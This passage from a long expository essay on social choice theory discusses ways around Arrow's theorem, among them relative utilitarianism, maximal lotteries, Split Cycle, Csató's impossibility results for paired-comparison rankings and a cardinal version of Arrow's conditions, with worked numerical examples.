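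Comparisons of well-being between people can be partial. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models a society in which it is possible to tell who is better off in some cases but not in others. He reports that even very weak assumptions of this kind can rule out many options. Partial comparison is closer to everyday judgment than full comparison or none. Most people would agree that losing a home matters more to one person than a slightly longer commute does to another, even if they couldn't say how many times more.

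### Whether comparability is necessary

Sen's theorem leaves another way out, which is to give up independence. One rule that does this is relative utilitarianism. It rescales each person's utilities so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then adds them up. Changing anyone's unit or zero has no effect, because the rescaling removes both. Here is an example with two people:

| | A | B | C |
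|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's utilities | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Person 2's utilities | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Sum after rescaling | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Person 2's utilities if C is worth 20 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| New sum after rescaling | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

At first, the group prefers B to A. When person 2 comes to like C more, the group prefers A to B, although nobody's utility for A or B has changed. The cause is the same as in the AHP's ideal mode, where a new best score shrinks all the others.

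Because of such rules, many theorists now reject the view that social choice requires comparable utilities. Baccelli quotes Fleurbaey and the economist Peter Hammond, who wrote in 2004 that this requirement "should not be regarded as a sine qua non". In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) also recommend giving up IIA. They discuss a theory that bases interpersonal comparisons on people's preferences about being in someone else's position. People can differ in these preferences too, so the theory has to combine them, which again raises a problem like Arrow's.

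Baccelli replies that rules without independence still compare people, only in less obvious ways. Relative utilitarianism compares how far up each person's own range an option lies. Borda's rule compares how many options each person ranks below a given option. Third options help because they provide a standard for such comparisons. Product rules also compare people. They don't require anyone to coordinate units, but once utilities form a ratio scale, one person's ratio of 3 is larger than another's ratio of 2 on every permitted scale. Baccelli concludes that social choice needs interpersonal comparisons of something, though not necessarily of welfare.

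Fleurbaey and Hammond had considered this weaker claim and doubted that it was very profound, since even choosing a dictator requires comparing something. Baccelli is more persuasive, because the claim explains why several apparently different escapes from Arrow's theorem work. But a comparison can be possible without being good. Relative utilitarianism gives the same utility range to someone who barely cares about the outcome as to someone whose livelihood depends on it. This may be a fair way to distribute influence, as one person, one vote is, but it does not measure whose preference is stronger.

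Arrow's position was less rigid than his early rejection of adding utilities suggests. According to Baccelli, even in 1951 Arrow mentioned that utilities might be compared between people by direct measurement or by reference to other options. In 1967, he wrote that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons", which comes close to Baccelli's point. In 1987, as Nebel recounts, he called himself "a kind of utilitarian manqué". He did not object to adding utilities if there was something to add, but he did not know where the utilities would come from.

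*Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) is more critical. It calls Arrow's independence condition "an unfortunate idea" and blames his insistence on it on logical positivism, whose followers were suspicious of anything unobservable. Wikipedia's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* reports that Arrow later accepted that his theorem does not apply to methods such as score voting, in which voters rate the candidates and the ratings are added up. That is correct, but score voting treats the voters' scales as comparable, because a score of 8 out of 10 has the same effect on the total whoever gives it. If those scales are only separate interval scales, the total depends on arbitrary units, just as the sums for A and B did in the first example.

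## Majority margins as weights

Score voting adds up numbers that voters supply. A group can also get numbers from plain rankings by calculating the majority margin for each pair of options. A margin measures how lopsided the vote is, not how strongly voters feel.

### What IIA lets margins decide

Under IIA, a group may rank A and B by counting how many people prefer each to the other, and it may require a bare majority or a larger one. The margins between other pairs must not affect the result. Borda's rule violates this condition because it adds up each option's margins against all the others.

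A high enough threshold prevents cycles. With four options, suppose the group prefers x to y only if more than three quarters of the voters do. If these preferences formed a cycle of four, fewer than a quarter of the voters would disagree with each link, so at least one voter would agree with all four links. That voter's preferences would be cyclic, which is impossible if each voter ranks the options. However, *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley 2022) points out that the threshold becomes impractically high as the number of options grows. With ten options it is 90%.

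Other rules that satisfy IIA have a similar problem. In 1977, Julian Blau and Rajat Deb studied rules that satisfy IIA, never produce a cycle, treat all options alike and never penalise an option for gaining support. They showed that if such a rule is used with four options and the voters are divided into four groups in any way, at least one group can veto any preference that all its members oppose. If there are at least as many options as voters, at least one voter has this veto.

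### Choosing a mixture

A group has more room if it can choose a mixture of options, such as a lottery or a division of a budget. Brandl and Brandt illustrate this with 100 delegates who must divide a national budget between four departments. There are four proposals:

| | A | B | C | D | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25.0% |
| Transportation | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 26.7% |
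| Health | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30.0% |
| Military | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 18.3% |

Twenty-five delegates rank the proposals A, B, C, D; 20 rank them B, A, C, D; 45 rank them C, A, D, B; and 10 rank them D, B, C, A. A therefore beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. D beats B by 10 but loses to A and C by 80 each, so every proposal loses to at least one other.

To compare two mixtures p and q, Brandl and Brandt's rule takes the average margin between their components:

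the sum of p(x) × q(y) × (margin of x over y) over all options x and y,

where p(x) is the share of x in p. The group prefers p if the result is positive. In terms of lotteries, we draw one option from each mixture and pick a delegate at random. The group prefers p if that delegate is more likely to prefer the option from p than the option from q.

The best mixture is 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C. Its average margins over the four proposals are:

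- **over A:** 1/6 × (−40) + 2/3 × 10 = 0
- **over B:** 1/6 × 40 + 2/3 × (−10) = 0
- **over C:** 1/6 × (−10) + 1/6 × 10 = 0
- **over D:** 1/6 × 80 + 1/6 × (−10) + 2/3 × 80 = 65

This mixture ties with A, B and C and beats D. No other mixture can beat it, because its result against a mixture is an average of its results against A, B, C and D.

When three options form a cycle, each one's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins here are 10 between B and C, 10 between C and A, and 40 between A and B, so A, B and C get shares in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4. For Condorcet's three voters, each option gets a third. The same reasoning applies to rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to mix the three moves. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an unbeaten mixture exists for any set of margins.

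### Why this rule is the only one

Brandl and Brandt describe people's preferences with a kind of utility that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced in 1982. It assigns a number to each pair of options instead of each option. The number φ(x, y) is the strength of a person's preference for x over y, so φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). For mixtures, φ is the average over all pairs of components, weighted by their shares. Ordinary utilities are the special case φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), where u(x) is the score of x. In general, φ may also have a cyclic part.

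Suppose that each person's preferences and the group's take this form, and that people may rank the options in any order. Suppose also that the rule treats everyone alike, respects unanimous preferences, and satisfies the version of IIA for sets of options used in Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem.

Brandl and Brandt prove that, with at least four options, such a rule can exist only if every strict preference has the same strength. Each person's φ(x, y) is then 1, 0 or −1. With at least five options, the only rule that meets the conditions adds up these numbers, which gives the majority margins. The budget example illustrates this rule, but it has only four options, so the uniqueness result does not cover it.

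A tied vote helps to explain why IIA rules out individual intensities. Suppose the rule adds up strengths, and a preference for one's first choice over one's last counts as 1.2 while every other preference counts as 1. If one voter ranks A first and B last, and another ranks B just above A, the sum favours A by 0.2. If the first voter instead ranks A just above B, and the second ranks B first and A last, the sum favours B by 0.2. The result has reversed although neither voter has changed which of the two they prefer, so the rule violates IIA.

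The argument relies on equal votes, since unequal ones can prevent ties. Brandl and Brandt give an example in which three people's votes count 2, 3 and 4 times. A strong preference can count for anything below 1.25 without changing the result for any pair, because at 1.25 the person with 4 votes could tie with the other two combined (4 × 1.25 = 2 + 3).

Arrow's conditions in this setting rule out differences in the strength of an individual's preferences, but the strength of the group's preferences must be free to vary. If one voter prefers A to both B and C and likes those two equally, while another likes A and B equally and prefers both to C, the group prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 1 and A to C by 2. Brandl and Brandt show that no rule meets their conditions if the group's preferences must all have equal strength too. In the budget example, treating A's 40-vote win like the 10-vote wins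 would change the best mixture to a third each of A, B and C.

Saaty's school takes almost the opposite position, that individual strengths of preference make Arrow's conditions achievable. The two results do not contradict each other, because the geometric mean needs only ratio independence, while Brandl and Brandt keep IIA. But Brandl and Brandt's theorem does not support the idea that more detailed individual judgments help. It even requires cardinally inconsistent judgments, because any ranking of three options without ties has a cyclic part when every preference counts as 1.

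### What the mixture rule costs

The rule gives up transitivity, and for individuals as well as the group. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C, D must prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give the better result. Compare three prospects:

- C for certain;
- a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of D;
- a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of D.

C beats the lottery between A and D with probability 60%. The lottery between A and D beats the lottery between B and D with probability 40% and loses to it with probability 36%. The lottery between B and D beats C with probability 60%. The person's preferences among C and the two lotteries therefore form a cycle, even though their ranking of the four options is transitive.

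Brandl and Brandt reply that transitivity matters mainly because it guarantees a best choice, and their rule always provides one. The best mixture also stays the same when rejected options disappear, for example if D withdraws. Arrow himself suggested in 1951 that allowing lotteries, with "such a broader concept of rationality", might resolve the paradox.

That defends the group's cycles better than it defends the assumption about individuals. A delegate who ranks the proposals A, B, C, D must prefer a mixture of 2/3 A and 1/3 C to B, even if B is nearly as good as A and C is terrible. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their budget example also leaves out diminishing returns to spending. They cite experiments in which people's choices between lotteries formed such cycles, but the theorem assumes that everyone chooses this way. If individuals and the group must have ordinary utilities instead,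 the only remaining rule is approval voting, which works only when each person sorts the options into two classes.

Under this rule, gaining support can also reduce an option's share. Suppose ten of the delegates who rank B, A, C, D move A to first place. A's margin over B rises from 40 to 60, and no other margin changes. The best mixture becomes 1/8 A, 1/8 B and 3/4 C. The added support for A over B lowers A's share and raises C's, although all ten delegates rank C below both A and B.

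This way of choosing the best mixture is known as maximal lotteries. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965, and Fishburn studied it in 1984. In 2016, Brandl, Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig derived it from two other principles: two electorates that separately choose the same mixture should also choose it together, and nobody should be able to manipulate the result by adding near-copies of an option. They described an electorate in their proof only by the share of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result to elections with a definite number of voters.

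### Breaking cycles with Split Cycle

A town cannot divide the office of mayor among several candidates, and it may not want to draw lots. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, propose a method that uses margins to choose among single options. In each majority cycle, it marks the win with the smallest margin, or all such wins if several tie. After checking every cycle, it discards the marked wins. The remaining wins count as defeats, and any undefeated option can win.

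At least one option is always undefeated. If every option were defeated, we could trace the defeats back from option to option until they formed a cycle. No such cycle can exist, because the method has already discarded the weakest win in every cycle.

The table applies the method to nine voters, divided differently among Condorcet's three rankings in each row. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A in every row.

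| Voters with A, B, C | Voters with B, C, A | Voters with C, A, B | A over B | B over C | C over A | Undefeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | C |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | A, B and C |

In the first row, Split Cycle discards C's win over A, so A is undefeated. In the second, it discards B's win over C, so C is undefeated. The third row has no single weakest win, so the method discards all three.

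In each row, three voters rank B, C, A, and only they prefer B to A. We can therefore suppose that the same three voters have that ranking in every row and that the others only move C between last place and first, so nobody changes their ranking of A and B. But A defeats B in the first two rows and not in the third, so Split Cycle violates IIA.

It satisfies a weaker condition, which *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) calls Coherent IIA. If x defeats y, Coherent IIA requires x still to defeat y after other options drop out or the margins on other pairs shrink, as long as every voter's preference between x and y stays the same. While those preferences stay fixed, only new or stronger cycles may cancel a defeat, as in the third row.

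Changing votes on other pairs also cannot reverse a defeat, a condition known as weak IIA. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) derives it from Coherent IIA. If x defeated y in one profile and y defeated x in another with the same votes on that pair, removing all other options would preserve both defeats, so the same two-option election would have opposite results. Borda's rule fails even weak IIA, as the reversal in Saari's 33-voter example showed.

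Coherent IIA also rules out some spoilers that Maskin's weaker version of IIA allows. Suppose three voters prefer A to C and two prefer C to A. Then option B is added and everyone ranks it directly below C, so three voters rank A, C, B and two rank C, B, A. Under Borda's rule, C now wins by 12 points to 11, although B comes last and a majority prefers A to B. Coherent IIA forbids this because it requires C to still defeat A when B is removed, and without B, A beats C by three votes to two. Holliday and Pacuit's argument is stronger on this point, since preventing spoilers was Maskin's main reason for keeping a form of IIA.

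They also prove that Split Cycle is the most decisive rule that satisfies Coherent IIA and five more familiar conditions, such as treating all voters and options alike. Every defeat under any other such rule is also a defeat under Split Cycle. Split Cycle can still leave several options undefeated, even when no two margins are equal. In the budget example, only A's wins over B and D and C's win over D count as defeats. A and C are both undefeated, so the group needs a tiebreaker. Split Cycle eliminates B, whereas the best mixture gives B a sixth of the weight.

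### The advantage–standard model

Holliday and Kelley offer a general account of how such rules avoid Arrow's conclusion. In their model, a group strictly prefers x to y exactly when

advantage of x over y > standard for x over y.

The advantage of x over y depends only on how voters rank x and y, and y's advantage over x is the same number with the opposite sign. The standard depends on the rest of the profile and is never negative. Similarly, whether someone counts as tall depends on both their own height and the heights of the people around them.

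Majority rule fits the model, with the margin as the advantage and a standard that is always 0. Any rule that satisfies IIA also fits, with a constant standard. Under Split Cycle, the advantage is again the margin, but the standard depends on the chains of majority wins that lead from y back to x. A chain's strength is its smallest margin, and the standard is the strength of the strongest chain. For A against B in the table, the only chain back runs from B to C to A. Its strength is 1 in the first two rows and 3 in the third, so A's margin of 3 exceeds the standard only in the first two rows.

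The model requires weak IIA and also requires that we can order the possible votes on x and y by how much they favour x, with the same order whatever the rest of the profile is. Holliday and Kelley prove that a rule fits the model exactly when it meets both requirements.

Two other rules that fit show how differently the standard can work:

- **Covering** lets x beat y only if a majority prefers x to y and every option with a majority over x also has one over y. In the budget example, this leaves only A's win over D.
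- **Ranked Pairs** accepts majority wins from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted.

The model also explains why, under some rules, a new voter who ranks an option first cannot make it lose. Suppose the advantage is the margin and one ballot can change the standard by at most 1. If a new voter ranks x first, every other option's margin over x falls by 1. The standard for beating x falls by at most 1, so an option that did not beat x before cannot beat it now. Split Cycle has this property, but Ranked Pairs does not.

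These rules escape Arrow's theorem by giving up IIA and part of the ordering condition. Neither concession is enough alone. A rule that keeps IIA and merely avoids cycles still produces Blau and Deb's vetoes. A theorem that Nick Baigent published in 1987 covers rules that keep complete and transitive rankings and relax IIA only to weak IIA. With at least four options, any such rule that respects weak Pareto gives one voter a veto.

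Negative transitivity is the part of ordering that must be dropped. It requires that if the group prefers neither x to y nor y to z, it does not prefer x to z. The first row of the table violates this condition because A does not defeat C and C does not defeat B, but A defeats B.

Some of these rules also give up completeness. Arrow defended completeness by arguing that some outcome will occur whatever the group does. Holliday and Kelley answer that choosing requires only an option that nothing beats, not a comparison of every pair. Their answer is convincing for an election with one winner.

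Path independence, which Arrow wanted from transitivity, is a harder case. Covering preserves it because its strict preferences are transitive, but Split Cycle does not. In the first row, Split Cycle chooses A from all three options, but a group that first chose between A and B and then compared the winner with C would end up with C. Holliday and Kelley argue that the two-stage vote is unfair to B's supporters because the final choice ignores B's majority over C. That is a reasonable defence of electing A, but if a group must vote in stages, whoever sets the agenda can still influence the result.

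A group that wants weights or a full ranking gets less from these rules than from Borda's rule. In the budget example, neither covering nor Split Cycle ranks B against D, although 55 of the 100 delegates prefer D to B.

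## Impossibility theorems for weighted comparisons

Borda's rule can rank every option because every pair has a majority margin, but real comparisons often have gaps. For example, Andre Agassi played Boris Becker 14 times but never played Björn Borg (Csató 2018, *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments*). That paper and Csató's *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2018) prove impossibility theorems for methods that rank options from such data. These theorems allow strengths of preference as input, so replacing rankings with numbers does not avoid them.

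### Results, gaps and irrelevant matches

Csató describes the comparisons with two matrices. The matches matrix gives m_ij, the number of comparisons between options i and j, which can be 0, 1 or more. The results matrix gives r_ij, i's net result in those comparisons. One comparison counts as 1 for a full win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a full loss, with values in between for narrower results, so r_ij lies between −m_ij and m_ij. Ratio judgments also fit this format. On Saaty's scale, for example, base-9 logarithms turn "nine times better" into 1 and "twice as good" into 0.32.

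A ranking method uses the two tables to give each option a score. The ranking follows the scores, so it is always complete and transitive. There is no list of voters, so there is no condition about dictators.

The first of Csató's conditions, independence of irrelevant matches (IIM), requires a method to rank options i and j the same way in any two data sets that differ only in the comparisons between two other options, k and l. IIM is weaker than Arrow's IIA because a third option can still affect the ranking of i and j through its own comparisons with them. Borda's rule violates IIA but satisfies IIM, since an option's total depends only on its own comparisons.

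### Self-consistency

The other condition, self-consistency, comes from a 1997 paper by Pavel Chebotarev and Elena Shamis and also appears in their 2006 survey of more than forty results, *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*. It requires a method to reward good results and strong opponents. To compare i with j, we pair each of i's comparisons with one of j's. If in every pairing i's result is at least as good as j's and i's opponent ranks at least as high as j's opponent, then i must rank at least as high as j. If, in addition, i's result is better or i's opponent ranks higher in any pairing, i must rank strictly higher than j.

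The condition is called self-consistency because the method's own scores determine which opponents are strong. It applies only when i and j have the same number of comparisons. If some pairs meet more than once, we divide the data into rounds in which each pair meets at most once, then match i's comparisons with j's within each round.

Csató illustrates the condition with four options. Nobody has compared 1 with 4 or 2 with 3.

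| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| 1 | beat 2, beat 3 |
| 2 | lost to 1, beat 4 |
| 3 | lost to 1, beat 4 |
| 4 | lost to 2, lost to 3 |

Options 2 and 3 have the same results against the same opponents, so they must tie. Options 1 and 4 also have the same two opponents. Option 1 beat both and option 4 lost to both, so 1 must rank above 4.

Suppose that 2 ranks at least as high as 1. We first match 1's win over 2 with 2's loss to 1. Option 1 has the better result, against an opponent at least as strong. We then match 1's win over 3 with 2's win over 4. These results are equal, but 3 is stronger than 4, because 3 is tied with 2 in the ranking, 2 ranks at least as high as 1 by supposition, and 1 ranks above 4. Self-consistency therefore puts 1 above 2, which contradicts the supposition.

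A similar argument ranks 2 above 4. If 4 ranked at least as high as 2, we could pair 2's win over 4 with 4's loss to 2, and 2's loss to 1 with 4's loss to 3. Option 2 would do better in both pairings. The only self-consistent ranking is therefore 1, then 2 and 3 tied, then 4.

Self-consistency does not always determine a single ranking. In another of Csató's examples, six options form a ring and each is compared only with its two neighbours. Option 1 beats 6, 3 beats 4, and the other four comparisons are draws. One self-consistent ranking puts 1, 2 and 3 level, ahead of 4, 5 and 6, which are also level. Another puts 5 first, then 4 and 6 level, then 1 and 3 level, and 2 last, so both losers finish above the options that beat them. Self-consistency allows this because 1 and 3 each drew with 2, the lowest-ranked option, so no pairing of opponents makes those of 1 and 3 at least as strong as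 those of 4 and 6.

### Why no method meets both conditions

The proof needs only four options and four comparisons:

| Comparison | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | draw | draw |
| 2 and 3 | draw | draw |
| 1 and 4 | draw | draw |
| 3 and 4 | 4 wins | 3 wins |

In version A, options 1 and 3 have both met options 2 and 4. Option 1 drew with both, while option 3 drew with 2 and lost to 4, so self-consistency requires ranking 1 above 3. Options 2 and 4 have both met options 1 and 3. Option 2 drew with both, while option 4 drew with 1 and beat 3, so self-consistency also requires ranking 4 above 2.

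Now suppose that option 2 ranks at least as high as option 1. The order is then 4, 2, 1, 3, with a possible tie between 2 and 1. Option 1 has two draws, against 2 and 4, and option 2 has two draws, against 1 and 3. Since 2 ranks at least as high as 1, and 4 ranks above 3, option 1 has drawn against stronger opponents and must rank above option 2. This contradicts the supposition, so 1 ranks above 2 in version A.

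Version B is the same except that 1 and 2 swap roles, as do 3 and 4, so the same argument puts 2 above 1. But the two versions differ only in the comparison between 3 and 4, so IIM requires the same ranking of 1 and 2 in both, and no method can meet both conditions.

Adding up each option's results gives options 1 and 2 a total of 0 in both versions. These row sums satisfy IIM, but they don't reflect that option 1 drew with the winner and option 2 with the loser in version A. Least-squares scores, which HodgeRank uses, take this into account. In version A, they are 0.375 for option 4, 0.125 for 1, −0.125 for 2 and −0.375 for 3. In version B, the order reverses, which violates IIM.

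### The part played by cycles and strengths

This proof does not use strengths of preference. Every result is a win, a loss or a draw, so the argument would be the same if the judge found option 4 only slightly better than option 3.

The data contain no cycle of strict preferences. But if a draw means indifference, version A contains a cycle with ties: 4 beats 3, 3 draws with 2, 2 draws with 1, and 1 draws with 4. No scores can reproduce all four results.

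A variant of the argument shows that the conflict can arise without this cycle. Without the comparison between 1 and 2, the options form a chain in which 1 meets 4, 4 meets 3, and 3 meets 2. The variant also requires the method to ignore the options' labels, which self-consistency does not guarantee. Csató shows that when four options in a chain all draw with their neighbours, self-consistency even allows a ranking without ties.

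If all three comparisons are draws, the chain is the same from either end, so 1 and 2 must tie. Now suppose instead that 4 beats 3. By IIM, 1 and 2 still tie. The only result for 1 is a draw with 4, and the only result for 2 is a draw with 3, so self-consistency requires 4 and 3 to tie as well. But 4 beat 3, and their other results are draws with equally strong opponents, so self-consistency also requires 4 to rank above 3, which is a contradiction.

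These judgments contain no cycle and no contradiction in strength. A consistent judge could have made them by comparing only three of the six possible pairs and finding 1 and 4 equal, 4 twice as good as 3, and 3 and 2 equal. Saaty's remedy of making judgments more consistent therefore cannot remove this conflict, which comes from the missing comparisons.

The chain also shows that IIM is the condition to give up. Nobody has compared 1 with 2, so the only evidence about them comes from comparisons involving 3 and 4. If 1 equals 4, 4 is better than 3, and 3 equals 2, then 1 is presumably better than 2. But under IIM, the ranking of 1 and 2 cannot depend on the comparison between 3 and 4. *Paired comparisons analysis* (González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann, 2014) calls IIM "a property one would rather not have" when players face different opponents, and Csató's theorem strengthens the case for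 that view.

### When every pair meets equally often

The impossibility holds even if every option must have two comparisons, no pair may meet more than once, and every decisive result must be a full win, because the data in the proof meet all three requirements. It does not hold with three options, because every comparison then involves at least one of any two options, so IIM rules nothing out.

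The impossibility also disappears in a round-robin tournament, where every pair meets equally often. Row sums always satisfy IIM, and here they are also self-consistent. Suppose each of i's results is at least as good as the result of j paired with it. Then i's total is at least as high as j's, and higher if any result is better. If all the results are equal, the totals are equal too, and self-consistency could fail only if some of i's opponents were stronger than their counterparts and none were weaker. This can't happen in a round robin. Because i and j have equal totals and the same opponents apart from each other, their opponents' scores add up to the same amount. So if no opponent of i is weaker than its counterpart, none can be stronger.

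Complete comparison matrices are round robins, and the row geometric mean is the row-sum method applied to logarithms. It therefore also satisfies both conditions. The eigenvector method violates IIM even on complete matrices, as Csató shows with four options:

| | Option 1 against 2, 3, 4 | Option 2 against 3, 4 | Option 3 against 4 | Eigenvector weights of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 1, 3 | 2, 1 | 1 | 0.325, 0.286 |
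| After | 1, 1, 3 | 2, 1 | 4 | 0.288, 0.292 |

The judge changes only the comparison between options 3 and 4, but options 1 and 2 swap places under the eigenvector method. A rise in option 3's weight helps option 2 more than option 1, because the judge rates option 2 twice as good as option 3 and option 1 equal to option 3. The row geometric mean keeps option 1 ahead, because the products of the first two rows stay at 3 and 2.

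### Weaker conditions for incomplete data

When some comparisons are missing, a method can satisfy one condition fully and a weaker form of the other. Csató considers three methods. Besides row sums and least squares, there is the generalised row sum, which Chebotarev proposed in 1989. It gives option i the score

x_i = (1 + ε × m × n) × s_i + ε × the sum of m_ij × (x_j − x_i) over all other options j.

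Here s_i is i's row sum, n is the number of options and m is the largest number of comparisons between any two of them. The second term adjusts the score for the strength of i's opponents, and the positive number ε controls how large this adjustment is. As ε approaches 0, the scores approach the row sums. As ε grows, the ranking approaches that of least squares.

| Condition | Row sums | Generalised row sum and least squares |
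|---|---|---|
| IIM | yes | no |
| IIM for evenly compared groups | yes | yes |
| Self-consistency | no | yes |
| Weak self-consistency | yes | yes |

Weak self-consistency drops half of self-consistency, the requirement that equal results against stronger opponents earn a higher rank. This makes it compatible with row sums. In a Swiss-system chess tournament, where players do not all meet the same opponents, row sums let players with weaker opponents collect points more easily.

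The weaker form of IIM applies only to groups whose members have all met any given outsider equally often. Comparisons inside such a group must not affect how the method ranks the outsiders, and comparisons among the outsiders must not affect how it ranks the members. In the four-option proof, options 3 and 4 do not form such a group because option 1 has met 4 but not 3, so the weaker form allows the result between 3 and 4 to affect the ranking of options 1 and 2. In a round robin, every group qualifies, and the weaker form is equivalent to IIM.

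Adopting the weaker form of IIM is a smaller sacrifice than adopting weak self-consistency, because it keeps independence only where remote comparisons favour neither option. Csató also finds self-consistency harder to dispute than IIM. However, self-consistency is demanding in practice. Chebotarev and Shamis (2006), in *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two*, show that a class containing most known scoring methods violates a related condition, self-consistent monotonicity.

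### Two halves of a season

*Paired comparisons analysis* found that most ranking methods violate another condition, order preservation, but did not establish whether any reasonable method could satisfy it. Csató's second theorem answers this question.

Suppose a season has two halves, and all players play the same number of matches within each half. Order preservation requires that a player who ranks at least as high as another in both halves also ranks at least as high over the whole season. If that player ranks strictly higher in either half, they must also rank strictly higher overall.

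Csató proves that no self-consistent method can meet this condition, using the following season:

| First half | Second half |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 draw | 3 beats 1 |
| 2 and 3 draw | 3 beats 2 |
| 3 and 4 draw | 1 and 4 draw |
| 1 and 4 draw | 2 and 4 draw |

In the first half, players 1 and 3 have the same results against the same opponents, so they tie. Players 2 and 4 tie for the same reason. If 2 and 4 ranked above 1 and 3, player 1 would have drawn against stronger opponents than player 2 did, so 1 would have to rank above 2, a contradiction. The opposite order fails in the same way, so all four players tie.

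In the second half, players 1 and 2 tie because their results are identical. Player 3 ranks above player 4 after beating two opponents with whom player 4 only drew.

Order preservation therefore requires players 1 and 2 to tie over the whole season and player 3 to rank above player 4. Players 1 and 2 have the same results in the second half. In the first half, they drew with each other, player 2 drew with 3, and player 1 drew with 4. Since 3 is stronger than 4, self-consistency ranks 2 above 1, which contradicts the tie.

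In this proof, a tie in both halves becomes a lead over the season. Under least squares, a lead in both halves can also reverse over the season. Suppose player 1's first-half draw with player 2 and second-half draw with player 4 each become a very narrow win, worth 0.1. Player 1 then leads player 2 by 0.075 in the first half and by 0.05 in the second, but trails by 0.025 over the season. Csató describes such failures as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that appears in each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

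The reversal is defensible. Only the second-half results indicate that drawing with 3 is harder than drawing with 4, and a good method should use them to reassess the earlier draws. A league that publishes half-season tables may still find the reversal hard to explain.

For the same reason, a method cannot score each round separately and then combine the scores. In another of Csató's examples, player 1 beats player 4 in the first round while 2 and 3 do not play. In the second round, 1 draws with 2, and 3 draws with 4. If the method treats all players and rounds alike, 2 and 3 tie in each round and therefore overall. But self-consistency requires 2 to rank above 3, because each has one draw and 2's opponent, player 1, must rank above 3's opponent, player 4.

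A group of judges can face this problem too. If each judge compares only some pairs, deriving each judge's scores separately loses information that pooling the comparisons would reveal. With complete matrices, the row geometric mean avoids this loss because it gives the same result whether the judges' comparisons are combined before scoring or their scores are combined afterward. It also preserves any order that all the judges' rankings support.

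For complete matrices, this preservation of agreed rankings even implies IIM if the method ignores the options' labels. Csató's proof uses a cancellation. Suppose that a method ranks 1 at least level with 2, but that changing only the comparison between 3 and 4 puts 2 ahead. Take four matrices:

- the original;
- the changed matrix with every ratio inverted;
- the original with every ratio inverted and the labels 1 and 2 swapped;
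- the changed matrix with the labels 1 and 2 swapped.

Inverting every ratio must reverse the ranking, since merging a matrix with its inverse gives a complete tie. Option 1 therefore ranks at least as high as option 2 under each of the four matrices, and strictly higher under the two based on the changed matrix, so it should also rank strictly higher in the merged ranking. But every entry in the geometric mean of the four matrices is 1, so the options must tie.

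### Arrow's conditions for comparison matrices

Barbieri and colleagues also present a general form of Arrow's theorem for comparison matrices. Their result is a possibility theorem, although the paper has "Arrow's theorem" in its title. It shows that a procedure can meet Arrow's conditions once they are rewritten for cardinal judgments, which supports the claims made for the geometric mean.

Judgments are written in additive form, like logarithms of ratios. The entries can be ordinary numbers or elements of any partially ordered real vector space, such as pairs of numbers that record preferences on price and on quality. The group's procedure averages the judges' entries for each pair of options, then averages each row of the merged matrix to give each option's score. An average can be any function that returns x when all its inputs equal x and rises when all its inputs rise.

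| Rewritten condition | Any matrices | Weakly consistent matrices | Consistent matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | yes | yes | yes |
| Non-dictatorship, for weighted means | yes | yes | yes |
| Unanimity | not guaranteed | yes | yes |
| Independence | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | yes |

Unrestricted domain means only that the procedure accepts every profile of the kind in question. Every ranking fits some consistent matrix, so limiting the domain to consistent matrices does not exclude any ranking. Independence again means ratio independence, not Arrow's IIA, so the theorem contradicts neither Arrow's result nor the possibility theorem for the geometric mean.

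The proof of independence assumes that the merged matrix is consistent. If it is, and the group's entry for i over j is positive, then every entry in row i exceeds the corresponding entry in row j, so i gets the higher score. The ranking of i and j therefore depends only on the judges' entries for that pair. Weighted means of consistent matrices are always consistent, but medians can be inconsistent. The theorem still covers them, because they count as averages under the definition above.

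Here is a counterexample, in ratios, with three consistent judges. Judge 1 changes only the comparisons with option 3.

| | a12 | a23 | a13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, before | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Judge 1, after | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| Judge 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Median, before | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Median, after | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Before the change, the products of the first and second rows of the merged matrix are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1/2 × 8 = 4, so the row geometric mean puts option 2 first. Afterwards, the products are 2 and 1/4, so option 1 ranks above option 2, even though no judge has changed the ratio between them. The independence result is therefore correct for weighted geometric means but not for every average that the theorem covers.

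The result's scope is also limited when the entries are lists of numbers, because the scores are then lists too, and one option can score higher than another on price but lower on quality. The group may then be unable to rank them, whereas Arrow requires a complete ranking. This problem does not arise with ordinary numbers.

The non-dictatorship condition is also weaker than Arrow's, because it excludes a judge whose scores always become the group's scores but allows one whose preferences always prevail. This difference does not matter for weighted geometric means if ratios can be as large as the judges like, since any judge with a positive weight can then sometimes outweigh the others. It does matter on Saaty's whole-number scale, where a judge with more than 76% of the weight always prevails because that judge's mildest preference, a 2, outweighs a 9 from everyone else.

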